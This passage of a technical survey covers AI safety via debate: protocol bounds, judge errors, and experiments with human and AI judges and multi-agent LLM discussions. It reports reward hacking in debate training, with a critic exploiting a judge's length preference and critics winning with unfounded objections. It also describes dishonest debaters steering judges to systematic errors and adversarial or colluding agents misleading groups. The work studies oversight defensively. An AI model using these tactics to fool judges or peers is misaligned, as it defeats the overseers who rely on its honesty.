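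The limit applies to the total number of questions asked by Bob and the judge. In the debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge can settle a dispute by looking at one step, but only because Bob has already worked through all of them. The proof also assumes that the only way to learn about human answers is to ask for them. Sum-check avoids similar limits by using the formula behind the computation, but Li and colleagues remark that doing this with people would amount to reading the code that implements their judgment. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human answers, or better use of Bob's own ability to solve problems, would allow a protocol with fewer questions.

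### Robust computations with a single prover

If random checks provide most of the protection against dishonesty, a second debater may be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally capable AI models with proper incentives to argue, one of which is truthful. A model's incentive to be truthful depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be the case.

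Irving concedes part of this in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving. The theory treats the debaters as the same model or similar ones, and he expects a much stronger Alice to find arguments that Bob cannot defend against. The objection is weaker against the sensitivity-limited protocol, where Bob only solves a linear program and draws a random number, using only Alice's public messages. The judge could run a simple program to do this instead, which would make the debate an interactive proof with a single prover.

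Chen and colleagues design single-prover proofs for computations that are ε-robust, meaning that the output stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. If later questions depend on earlier answers, they have to follow correctly from the altered ones. Their cheapest protocol has three main steps:

1. Alice carries out the whole computation and records every question and answer. She sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents her from changing it later.
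2. She gives a short proof that she knows a record with this fingerprint and that, taking its answers as given, the computation produces the output she claims.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to people.

If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the prover's recorded answers must be wrong. The probability that all 2/ε checks miss the wrong answers is therefore at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below e⁻², or about 14%. With ε = 0.1, 20 checks miss 12% of the time and 44 checks miss less than 1% of the time, regardless of the record's length. The fingerprint protects only against a prover with limited computing power. A second version also works against a prover with unlimited computing power, but its number of human questions also grows with the number of layers in which questions depend on earlier answers.

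The computation as a whole has to be robust, and a tree of sub-claims can fail to be robust even if the majority at every level looks comfortable. If Alice counts 66 of 99 papers in favor at each of five levels, a liar can reverse the main conclusion by falsifying 17⁵ of the 99⁵ final answers, or about one in 6,700. A uniform random check would need about 31,000 human answers to find a lie with probability 99%, compared with about 4,100 under the 2026 debate protocol, which concentrates on the answers that matter. In the single-prover protocol, Alice would also have to collect all 9.5 billion answers for her record. In the debate, she only has to answer the 99 sub-claims at each of the five levels a run visits, but she must know those answers without working through everything beneath them.

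When the output depends on every answer, robustness fails completely. Chen and colleagues cite a result of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover proof can cover all computations that query an oracle. If the output is the exclusive OR of 1,000 unpredictable answers, one wrong answer reverses it, and the verifier can find that answer only by checking them all. If the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, Chen and colleagues can do without robustness, and a single query is enough. That might suit a database encoded in this form, but there is no obvious reason for human judgments to follow such a polynomial.

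### Is real evidence independent enough?

The bound of ρ⁻ᵈ covers every pattern of false sub-claims, including 17 papers that are wrong for the same reason, so it doesn't require independent evidence. Independence matters earlier, when people decide whether a majority of papers is a good reason to believe something.

Suppose that each of 99 papers reaches the right conclusion with probability 2/3. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If the papers instead draw on just three datasets, with 33 papers per dataset, and papers that share a dataset are either all right or all wrong, the majority is wrong 26% of the time. ρ depends only on how many papers Alice counts, so it is the same in both cases.

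The same problem affects the standard method for making a fragile argument stable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* replaces each question to the human oracle with many questions that bear on the same point and takes the majority answer. Each answer must be very likely to be right even given the other answers. Stability normally matters only for completeness, because Bob can counter a lie without it. But when the debaters create stability by majority vote, the truth of the conclusion depends on the answers being independent. The paper warns that the protocol doesn't check this and that no number of oracle queries can verify it.

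Chen and colleagues suggest that repetition, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people, could make many tasks robust. This works for careless mistakes, but UK AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated between judges and over time, so asking more people the same misleading question may get the same wrong answer again. The agenda's questions include how to recognize independent evidence in practice, how to test whether a topic has enough of it, and whether a debate could settle the matter itself.

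In principle, the last idea fits the sensitivity limit. Alice can add the sub-claim that the papers use separate data. Everything else depends on that sub-claim, so it raises ρ by one, as the shared method did. But the judge must be able to assess it, and Brown-Cohen and Irving treat it as an open question whether people can tell if even three pieces of evidence are independent. UK AISI expects most practical arguments to have at least one essential sub-claim, such as the initial interpretation of the problem, and each one raises ρ by one. With ten of them beside the 66 papers, ρ is about 13.9, and over five levels the guaranteed chance of catching a lie falls to about 1 in 516,000 per run.

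There is little empirical evidence about how often people can find stable arguments for true claims. Barnes thinks that the honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving says that later experiments have been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau proposes testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could offer a different, correct proof. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

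## Allowing for a judge who makes mistakes

The guarantees for debates about evidence assume that the judge answers the final question correctly. Real judges make mistakes, and how much a liar gains depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. A random error is a slip on a question that the judge would usually get right. A systematic error recurs whenever the question comes up, for instance because people share a misconception. Asking again, or asking more people, reduces random error but not systematic error. A debater who knows which questions the judge gets wrong can steer the debate toward them.

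### One wrong answer out of eight

Suppose a debate has three moves. Alice picks the left or right half of an argument, Bob picks one of the two pairs of questions in that half, and Alice picks one question from the pair. She wins if the judge answers yes.

| Half | Pair | Correct answers | Judge's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Questions 1 and 2 | yes, no | yes, no |
| Left | Questions 3 and 4 | no, no | yes, no |
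| Right | Questions 5 and 6 | no, no | no, no |
| Right | Questions 7 and 8 | no, no | no, no |

Alice's claim is false. She would lose against a judge who made no mistakes, because Bob could always choose a pair of questions where both answers were no. But this judge wrongly answers yes to question 3, though he gets the other seven questions right. Alice goes left, then picks question 1 or question 3, depending on Bob's choice, and wins every time. If the debate ended at a random question, it would reach the judge's mistake only one time in eight.

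Of the eight possible single errors, only those on questions 3 and 4 would help Alice by reversing the verdict. But she needs just one of them, provided she knows where it is.

Now suppose the judge gets any question wrong with probability 1/8 each time, instead of always getting question 3 wrong. Bob steers Alice to a pair without a yes, and she wins 1/8 of the time. If the judge takes the majority of 15 independent answers, her chance falls to about 1 in 6,000. With the fixed error on question 3, all 15 answers are yes, so she still always wins.

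### Random errors and repeated checks

Even random errors do harm when a protocol rarely catches a lie. With a sensitivity limit of 4 and five levels, the debate that rejects fragile arguments guarantees only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie in each run. Suppose the judge rejects 1 in 1,000 true final answers and accepts 1 in 1,000 false ones. The figures below are calculated from that bound and these assumed error rates, and are not a published result.

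An honest Alice with a true claim loses 0.100% of her runs, while a dishonest Alice who hides her lie as well as the bound allows loses 0.197%. The judge therefore accepts a true claim in 99.9% of runs and a false one in 99.8%, so the judge learns almost nothing from a single run about whether the claim is true.

Rejecting the claim after any loss in 4,700 runs catches 99% of lies if the judge is perfect, but if the judge errs once in 1,000 runs, the same rule also rejects 99% of true claims. The judge could instead count losses, expecting about five for a true claim and nine for a false one. Telling them apart with 99% reliability would take roughly 33,000 runs and require knowing the judge's error rate. If that rate might be 1 in 500, an honest Alice could lose as often as a liar would with a 1-in-1,000 judge, and extra runs would not separate the two cases.

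Putting each final question to three people and taking the majority verdict requires fewer answers. If their errors are independent, wrong rejections fall to about 3 in a million. The original rule then rejects a true claim only about 1.4% of the time and uses 14,100 answers in total.

None of this works against systematic errors. Alice chooses how to split the claim, so she may be able to place all her false answers on questions that people get wrong in the same way. The guaranteed chance of catching her then falls from 1 in 1,024 to zero.

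### Asking the judge to read less

A judge who reads less has fewer chances to make a mistake. *Debate is efficient with your time* defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and transcript combined, for the honest side to be able to force the right verdict. The transcript can be any length.

If a circuit with s logic gates computes the function, the judge needs to read at most log(s) + 3 bits. As in the debate about a written-out computation, Alice records every step, which here means the output of each gate, and Bob names a gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log(s) bits, and then three more bits for the output Alice gave and the gate's two inputs.

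For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits. This number can't be reduced much if the function depends on all n bits of its input. If a judge reads ℓ bits and chooses each position based on the bits already read, there are fewer than 2^ℓ positions it could ever read, so ℓ must be at least log n. A judge who chooses positions at random and may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log(n) − 3 bits.

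The paper's conclusion gives about 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. The theorem guarantees only some constant multiple of log n, which can be larger. For a circuit with n³ gates and the same input length, for example, the log(s) + 3 bound is 63 queries.

These results assume that the judge reads every bit correctly. If each reading independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a judge who reads 23 bits makes at least one error 21% of the time, while one who reads a million bits is almost certain to make one. If the circuit's inputs are human answers and only those answers can be wrong, the judge encounters an error at most 2% of the time, because the judge consults at most two of them.

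Reading less gives no such protection against a systematic error, because Bob chooses what the judge reads. Suppose people are wrong about one of a million input questions. An honest Alice records the correct output for a gate that uses this question. Bob can then point to the gate, the judge sees an apparent mismatch, and Alice loses, even if the conclusion would be the same with either answer. To avoid this, she would have to predict the judge's mistake and build it into her record.

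### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Geoffrey Irving suggested a remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may change the judge's answers to any set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors.

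In the eight-question tree, with ε = 1/8 and equal weight on every question, Bob picks question 3 and changes the judge's yes to no, so Alice's false claim fails. But a true claim must now hold even if Bob changes any one answer. If the correct answers to questions 1 and 3 were yes and the rest no, Alice's claim would be true, yet Bob could defeat it by changing either yes to no. She would be safe if the correct answers to all four questions on the left were yes. Like the sensitivity limit, the rule protects against lies but causes some true claims to fail.

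Bob cannot write down his whole set when there are enormously many possible questions. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob and asking it, one question at a time, whether to reject the judge's answer. Resetting the copy after each question keeps its choices consistent, and testing it on samples from μ shows whether it rejects too many answers. But the copy may need to have worked out a great deal in advance.

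The choice of μ matters more. Suppose people are wrong about 10,000 of a million everyday questions, or 1%, but trained debaters ask only 5,000 unusual ones. People could be wrong about all 5,000 without violating the 1% assumption. Developers can instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters ask, but they then need evidence that people are right about 99% of those.

A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply suggested giving a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and time. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the debate stops making useful progress, then lower it a little, though this wouldn't show that people's errors stay below ε.

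### Mixed juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) warn in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries may reduce the risk. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Voudouris and colleagues also predict that a jury with a shared bias will preserve the error, however many members it has.

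Suppose three judges each get 5% of questions wrong. A majority vote gets only 0.7% wrong if their mistakes are independent, but still 5% if all three make the same mistakes. Using judges who make different mistakes therefore leaves a liar fewer questions to exploit, but a liar who can steer the debate to one of those questions still wins.

A jury can do worse than a single judge on a misleading question. If each of seven independent judges has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 87% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right 29% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further.

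### Experiments with human judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much biased presentation changes human verdicts. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Four debates were neutral baselines. In the other 64, one side's arguments targeted one of four cognitive biases, and that side accused the real culprit in half of them. The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate.

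Biased presentation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant on its own, and the study was too small to tell whether their effects differed.

Liu and colleagues kept a biased debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the biased side and moved none away, so the 8.6 points are not an average for biased arguments in general. But nobody searched for the arguments that would work best on people, so a debater trained to win might have a larger effect. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the biased side chose it less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but this doesn't prove that a warning would help.

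Judges also found the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Every debate about a given story used the same speaking order, so each order was tested on only two stories, and part of the gap may come from some stories being easier.

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The five experiments involved 507 people, who chose between a true and a false statement. About half of the human judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

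Reading a debate on the question raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a baseline called consultancy, one AI model argued for an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong, and the judge asked questions. Consultancy did not change accuracy significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other afterwards did not raise accuracy further. Even after reading a debate, individual judges chose the false statement 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

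### Experiments with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to weaker AI models. The table shows the accuracy of models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
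| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models were still far more accurate than the human judges, probably because they already knew many of the facts, which left little room for debate to improve their accuracy.

Earlier results fit this explanation. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a story but hid it from the judges. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and the humans did better. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had no consistent benefit over having the judge answer directly.

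The jury experiments gave some support to the case for diversity. Carro and colleagues instructed the AI judges to begin with true or false beliefs. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels with members drawn at random from five models, but lowered it slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, in panels of seven copies of one model. In panels of three copies, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a lone judge with the wrong answer. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models. Carro and colleagues did not test the simplest form of mixed jury, in which different models vote without discussion.

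*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with checkable answers. It used five pairs, each with a stronger debater model and a weaker judge. A proposer gave an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In the baseline, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic.

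Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Adding the critic improved the score by 14.0 to 15.7 points for three pairs, although one of these gains shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs showed no significant change. In the three that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the other two, the judge worked out 67–82% of its correct verdicts for itself without a critic, but only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation of why the critic helped only some pairs as a hypothesis, because they tested only five.

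When the proposer defended its answer without a critic, judges became more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Where debate helped, it lowered the rate of accepting wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points and left the rate of rejecting right ones roughly unchanged. A lenient judge benefits a proposer with a wrong answer, and overall accuracy may not reveal this effect. The forum post *Can we trust the judge?* proposes describing judges with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true claims from false ones from a general leaning towards one verdict.

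### Training against a weak judge

Training gives a model many chances to discover a judge's systematic errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, which stayed fixed, acted as judge and set the rewards. In the baseline, the trained model played Alice, who wrote a solution for the judge to assess. In the debate version, the trained model also played Bob, who criticized the solution and received 1 minus Alice's reward. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

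The judge voted eight times on each solution, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. Averaging the votes reduces random error, but the baseline model still learned to win approval for wrong answers. As training continued, its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy with debate peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the known answers. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak. This matters more than the two-point gain over the baseline, because without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

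This success depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques, exploited the judge's preference for length and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players. In this case they could see which error Bob was exploiting, but a limit on length would not stop a debater who found a different one.

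Kenton and colleagues report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) also made solutions more accurate, but that the critic learned to win with unfounded objections. They point out that the model in that experiment had nearly mastered its easier problems before training began, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the length of its reasoning. No experiment has tested whether these differences in design explain the different results.

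The results on rebuttals also differ. Elasky and colleagues found that later speeches added nothing to the critic's opening statement. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from a rebuttal with their usual judge. But when they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, letting Alice reply to Bob improved both the verdicts and her accuracy. A rebuttal may therefore be worth adding only when the judge has trouble assessing the critique without it, or when the debaters are still learning.

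### How to report a dishonest debater's influence

None of these experiments compared the outcome with a dishonest debater to the outcome when everyone plays honestly, so their results can't give a bound on influence. In the neutral debates of Liu and colleagues, one side still had to accuse an innocent person. Carro and colleagues compared judges' answers with their earlier ones, Elasky and colleagues compared debate with one-sided advice, and Kenton and colleagues compared two ways of training.

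For a false claim, researchers should report

influence = Pr[judge accepts, dishonest debater] − Pr[judge accepts, stated honest baseline],

using the same questions and comparable judges in both conditions. For a true claim, they should report the corresponding increase in rejections. The two figures need to stay separate, since a lenient judge may be easy to push towards acceptance and hard to push towards rejection.

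The baseline has to specify what an honest debater does when its assigned side is wrong. For example, it might concede or argue only for what it believes. Researchers also need to check that the baseline debater follows this strategy, because instructing a model to do so is not enough. Kenton and colleagues instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions, but during training he learned to attack them anyway because winning earned him more reward.

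Suppose the judge accepts 60 of 200 false claims when the debater is dishonest and 40 of 200 under the honest baseline. The estimated influence is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 18, assuming the debates are independent. If all 400 debates came from four stories, as Liu and colleagues' debates did, the interval would not reflect how the result might change with new stories.

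An experiment also tests only the strategies its debaters happen to use, so it underestimates the dishonest debater's possible influence if a better strategy exists. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* instead assesses a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, which is closer to the worst case that a bound must cover. Researchers can approach that case in an experiment by training the dishonest debater against the same judge, and they can report how its influence changes as training continues.

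Researchers need results for each question type because a dishonest debater may be able to choose the type. If its influence is zero on nine types and 50 points on the tenth, the average over equal numbers of each is 5 points, but a debater who can steer every dispute to the tenth type has an influence of 50 points. When researchers test many types, however, one may look bad by chance, so they should measure the worst type again on new questions before relying on the figure.

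## Measuring one dishonest member's effect in group discussions among language models

Honest play is easier to define in a group discussion among language models than in a judged debate. Several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasons, revise their own over one or more rounds, and then vote. No model has an assigned side, so the honest baseline is the same group with every member trying to answer correctly.

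Researchers usually call these discussions multi-agent debate, but without a judge they are closer to collective coin flipping, since a fixed rule turns the members' final messages into an outcome. Unlike coin flippers, honest members usually lean towards a right answer, and they can change their minds. A dishonest member can therefore vote for a wrong answer and also persuade others to vote for it.

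### Beliefs that count other members' answers

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models such a discussion as counting. Each agent keeps a weight for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and it gives the answer with that probability. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent it saw give that answer, including itself.

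Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 4 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one, so their belief in the right answer is 0.8. If all five answer correctly, the weights become 9 and 1, and belief rises to 0.9. If only three do, belief falls to 0.7. On average, four answer correctly, which leaves belief at 0.8.

More generally, let an agent have total weight S and belief p, and let it read n answers that are right with average probability p̄. Its expected belief after the round is

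(Sp + np̄) / (S + n),

which equals p exactly when p̄ = p. An agent's belief in the right answer is therefore a martingale if it always equals the average belief of the members whose answers the agent reads. Identical agents who all read each other's answers meet this condition.

The sequence of expected outcomes used earlier to bound influence is by definition a martingale under honest play. But Choi and colleagues' result depends on a model of how agents learn, which real agents may not follow.

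Their result also describes each member separately. The group's vote can become less accurate even when its members' average belief stays the same, because members who have read the same answers tend to make the same mistakes. In the example, the average belief is still 0.8 after one round of discussion, but the vote's accuracy falls from 94.2% to 92.0%.

### Discussion compared with a simple vote

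Choi and colleagues tested groups of five honest agents on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. The table shows average accuracy when every agent could read every answer.

| Model | One agent | Vote without discussion | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

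Voting without discussion gave the best average for both models, and longer discussions did worse than shorter ones. The individual agents' average accuracy stayed roughly the same from round to round, as the martingale predicts. Results varied by task. Five rounds of discussion lowered Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic from 99% to 67%, while two rounds raised its accuracy on common-sense questions from 83% to 86%.

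Other experiments with honest groups also found little benefit from long discussions. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), extra rounds brought little improvement, but going from two agents to six raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 53.4% to 56.6%. In *When Order Matters* (2026), a pilot test on 50 difficult science questions found more benefit from discussion, but most of the gain came by the fourth round.

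*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared discussion with a vote among three agents. Discussion raised accuracy by about one percentage point for two models, and the result for a third was inconclusive. It also made the agents more likely to be wrong together, so a unanimous answer is weaker evidence after a discussion than before it.

### How discussion can improve beliefs

The martingale depends on agents giving every answer the same weight. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10 and give more weight to other agents' confident answers. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer rises if confident answers are more likely to be right.

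Language models are often confident when wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to state their confidence more accurately and to use the confidence other models stated. Averaged over six datasets, five Qwen2.5-7B agents scored 70.3% with ordinary discussion, 74.3% by voting without discussion, and 75.5% when they shared their confidence during discussion. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1-8B were 66.7%, 68.5% and 70.9%.

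Part of that gain could come from the extra training. To check this, Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to combine answers without the reward for accurate confidence. When both kinds of agent started from deliberately varied answers, those trained with the reward scored about two points higher for Qwen and one point higher for Llama.

Agents can also check each other's reasoning instead of only counting answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this private critique to the counting model. In each round, an agent's critique adds a total weight m, divided among the possible answers. Let δ be the expected weight it adds to the right answer, minus mp, the amount it would add if it merely followed the agent's current belief p. Under the same condition as before, belief rises on average by

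δ / (S + m + wn),

where w is the weight given to each of the n answers the agent reads. Since S grows every round, later rounds help less. The growing agreement between members also weakens the final vote.

To increase δ, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained models on pairs of the models' own solutions, which often had conflicting answers. They then tested groups of five on four sets of mathematics problems. One round of discussion raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B trained on pairs from 56.7% to 61.6%, but lowered that of a version with standard reasoning training from 54.2% to 53.6%. Two smaller models gained 3.5 and 1.7 points from discussion after training on pairs, compared with 0.1 and 0.8 points after standard training.

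In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) contrast the martingale result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025), under which discussion can beat a vote if at least one agent starts with an answer that clearly fits the truth better than the alternatives. Yoa and colleagues argue that the two results are compatible because they describe different situations. Both results assume that members report what they believe.

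### A member who never changes its answer

A simple averaging rule shows what happens when one member does not. This rule is an illustration and not the model of Choi and colleagues. Four honest members start with a belief of 0.8 in the right answer, while the fifth always reports a belief of 0. In each round, every honest member moves halfway towards the group's mean. If the honest belief is b, the mean is 4b/5, so the new belief is

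b/2 + (4b/5)/2 = 0.9b.

Belief therefore falls by a tenth of its current value each round, from 0.8 at the start to 0.58 after three rounds and 0.47 after five. It would stay at 0.8 if all five members were honest.

The group then votes. The table is based on the assumption that each honest member answers correctly with a probability equal to its current belief, independently of the others.

| Rounds before the vote | Honest members' belief | Accuracy with one dishonest member | Accuracy with five honest members |
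|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 82% | 94% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 69% | 94% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 45% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.47 | 27% | 94% |

In a single vote without discussion, the dishonest member has an influence of 0.12, because three of the four honest members must be right for the group to be right. After five rounds of discussion, its influence is 0.67, mostly from changing other members' votes.

In the counting model of Choi and colleagues, a member who always gives the wrong answer does less damage in later rounds, because the honest members have already accumulated evidence. If the honest members start with a weight of 4 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, their expected belief in the right answer falls to 0.72 after one round, 0.64 after three and 0.59 after five. It would approach zero if the discussion never ended, but very slowly.

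Good critique can offset this decline, but only if members give it a lot of weight. Adding the dishonest member to the model of Liu, Chen and colleagues changes the expected movement in belief to (δ − wp) / (S + m + wn). Even a critique that always favours the right answer has a δ of only m(1 − p). When belief p is 0.8, the critique's weight m must exceed 4w for belief to rise, so each honest member must give its own flawless critique more weight than the answers of four members combined.

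### Experiments with dishonest members

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early study, put one adversary in a group of three agents that answered questions and revised their answers over three rounds. The adversary argued for a wrong answer it had been given and never changed it. The researchers tested five models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law, with a sample of 100 questions per task.

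Compared with a fully honest group, the adversary generally lowered the accuracy of the final vote by 10 to almost 40 percentage points. Some of this drop would occur even if the adversary persuaded no one. If honest agents are independently right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time. If an adversary replaces one of them, the other two must both be right, which happens 64% of the time.

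Amayuelas and colleagues also report how the vote changed between the first round, when agents answered independently, and the last. The adversary was present throughout, so this comparison leaves out the immediate effect of its vote.

| Model | Average change over four tasks | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 points | −6 to +9 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −11 points | −17 to −9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −13 points | −23 to −9 |
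| Llama 3 8B | −19 points | −25 to −12 |
| GPT-3.5 | −24 points | −30 to −20 |

When Amayuelas and colleagues extended the discussion of the questions about misconceptions to as many as nine rounds, agents who had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger groups of up to six agents were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell from round to round.

A better adversary had a larger effect. When GPT-4o wrote several arguments and a second model selected the most convincing one, a gain of 2.6 points on the same questions became a loss of 5.0 points.

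A dishonest member can also stop a group from reaching any verdict. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents could settle on one of the numbers that honest members had initially proposed. Any of those numbers was acceptable, so the task resembles a coin flip more than a factual question does. Each group had eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and one to four malicious ones, with up to 50 rounds to agree. Each setting was run 25 times.

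Even one malicious agent sharply reduced the rate of valid agreement. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely ended with an invalid result. But the malicious agents were trying to prevent agreement, so the experiment does not show how well they could have steered a group to a number they chose.

Even with no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Mentioning that malicious agents might be present lowered the rate for Qwen3-14B from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. In experiments by Amayuelas and colleagues, however, a warning about an adversary generally improved accuracy, though not for every model.

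Berdoz and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues of Mixture-of-Agents, a system in which models build on each other's answers. In that study, a single deceptive agent was enough to cancel the benefit of using several models.

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger coalitions. When three of five agents colluded on a wrong answer, the final answer became wrong on 28.30% of the questions the group had answered correctly without the attack. Only 3.26% of the honest agents who started with the right answer abandoned it. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o, the model that held up best in the tests by Amayuelas and colleagues.

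Three colluders out of five would win every plain majority vote. They did far worse here, probably because a coordinating model read the final answers and reasons before deciding. This makes the setup partly a judged debate, so the 28.30% doesn't estimate the effect of colluders on a vote. The figure also includes only answers that went from right to wrong, so it isn't a net change in accuracy.

Some tests use weak models as the faulty members, including those in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), which have six rounds of communication. Such tests measure how well a group handles honest mistakes, and a weak model trying to help may do much less damage than a capable one trying to mislead.

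### Which defences have evidence behind them

Voting before any discussion is the defence with the most direct support. In the experiments of Amayuelas and colleagues, the first-round vote, which comes before discussion, was more accurate than the final vote in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The average difference was about 14 points. Choi and colleagues found that honest groups also did better on average without discussion, so for similar models and tasks this defence may not reduce accuracy even when every member is honest. It stops the dishonest member from persuading others, but that member still votes, which in the example lowers accuracy from 94% to 82%.

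Where discussion does help, as it did for the models trained by Liu, Chen and colleagues, a group can limit the number of rounds. Honest groups got most of the benefit early, and nine rounds did not help a group recover from an adversary. Yoa and colleagues limit discussion further by letting a lead agent answer alone unless it is uncertain, when it consults other agents one at a time. This method used only about 1.3 times as much text as a single agent. But a dishonest leader could appear certain and decide the answer alone.

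Choi and colleagues tried using the initial vote to steer the discussion. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. With five rounds, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from about 71% to 75%, still below the 76.9% achieved by voting without discussion. The tests used honest groups, but the rule should also make it harder for one dishonest member to win over an honest majority. However, it would also protect a majority that started out wrong.

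Weighting members by stated confidence could give a dishonest member more influence, because it can always claim to be certain. Suppose that in the averaging example the honest members each state a confidence of 5 and the dishonest member states 10. The dishonest member then has a third of the total weight instead of a fifth, and the honest members' belief falls to 0.46 after three rounds instead of 0.58.

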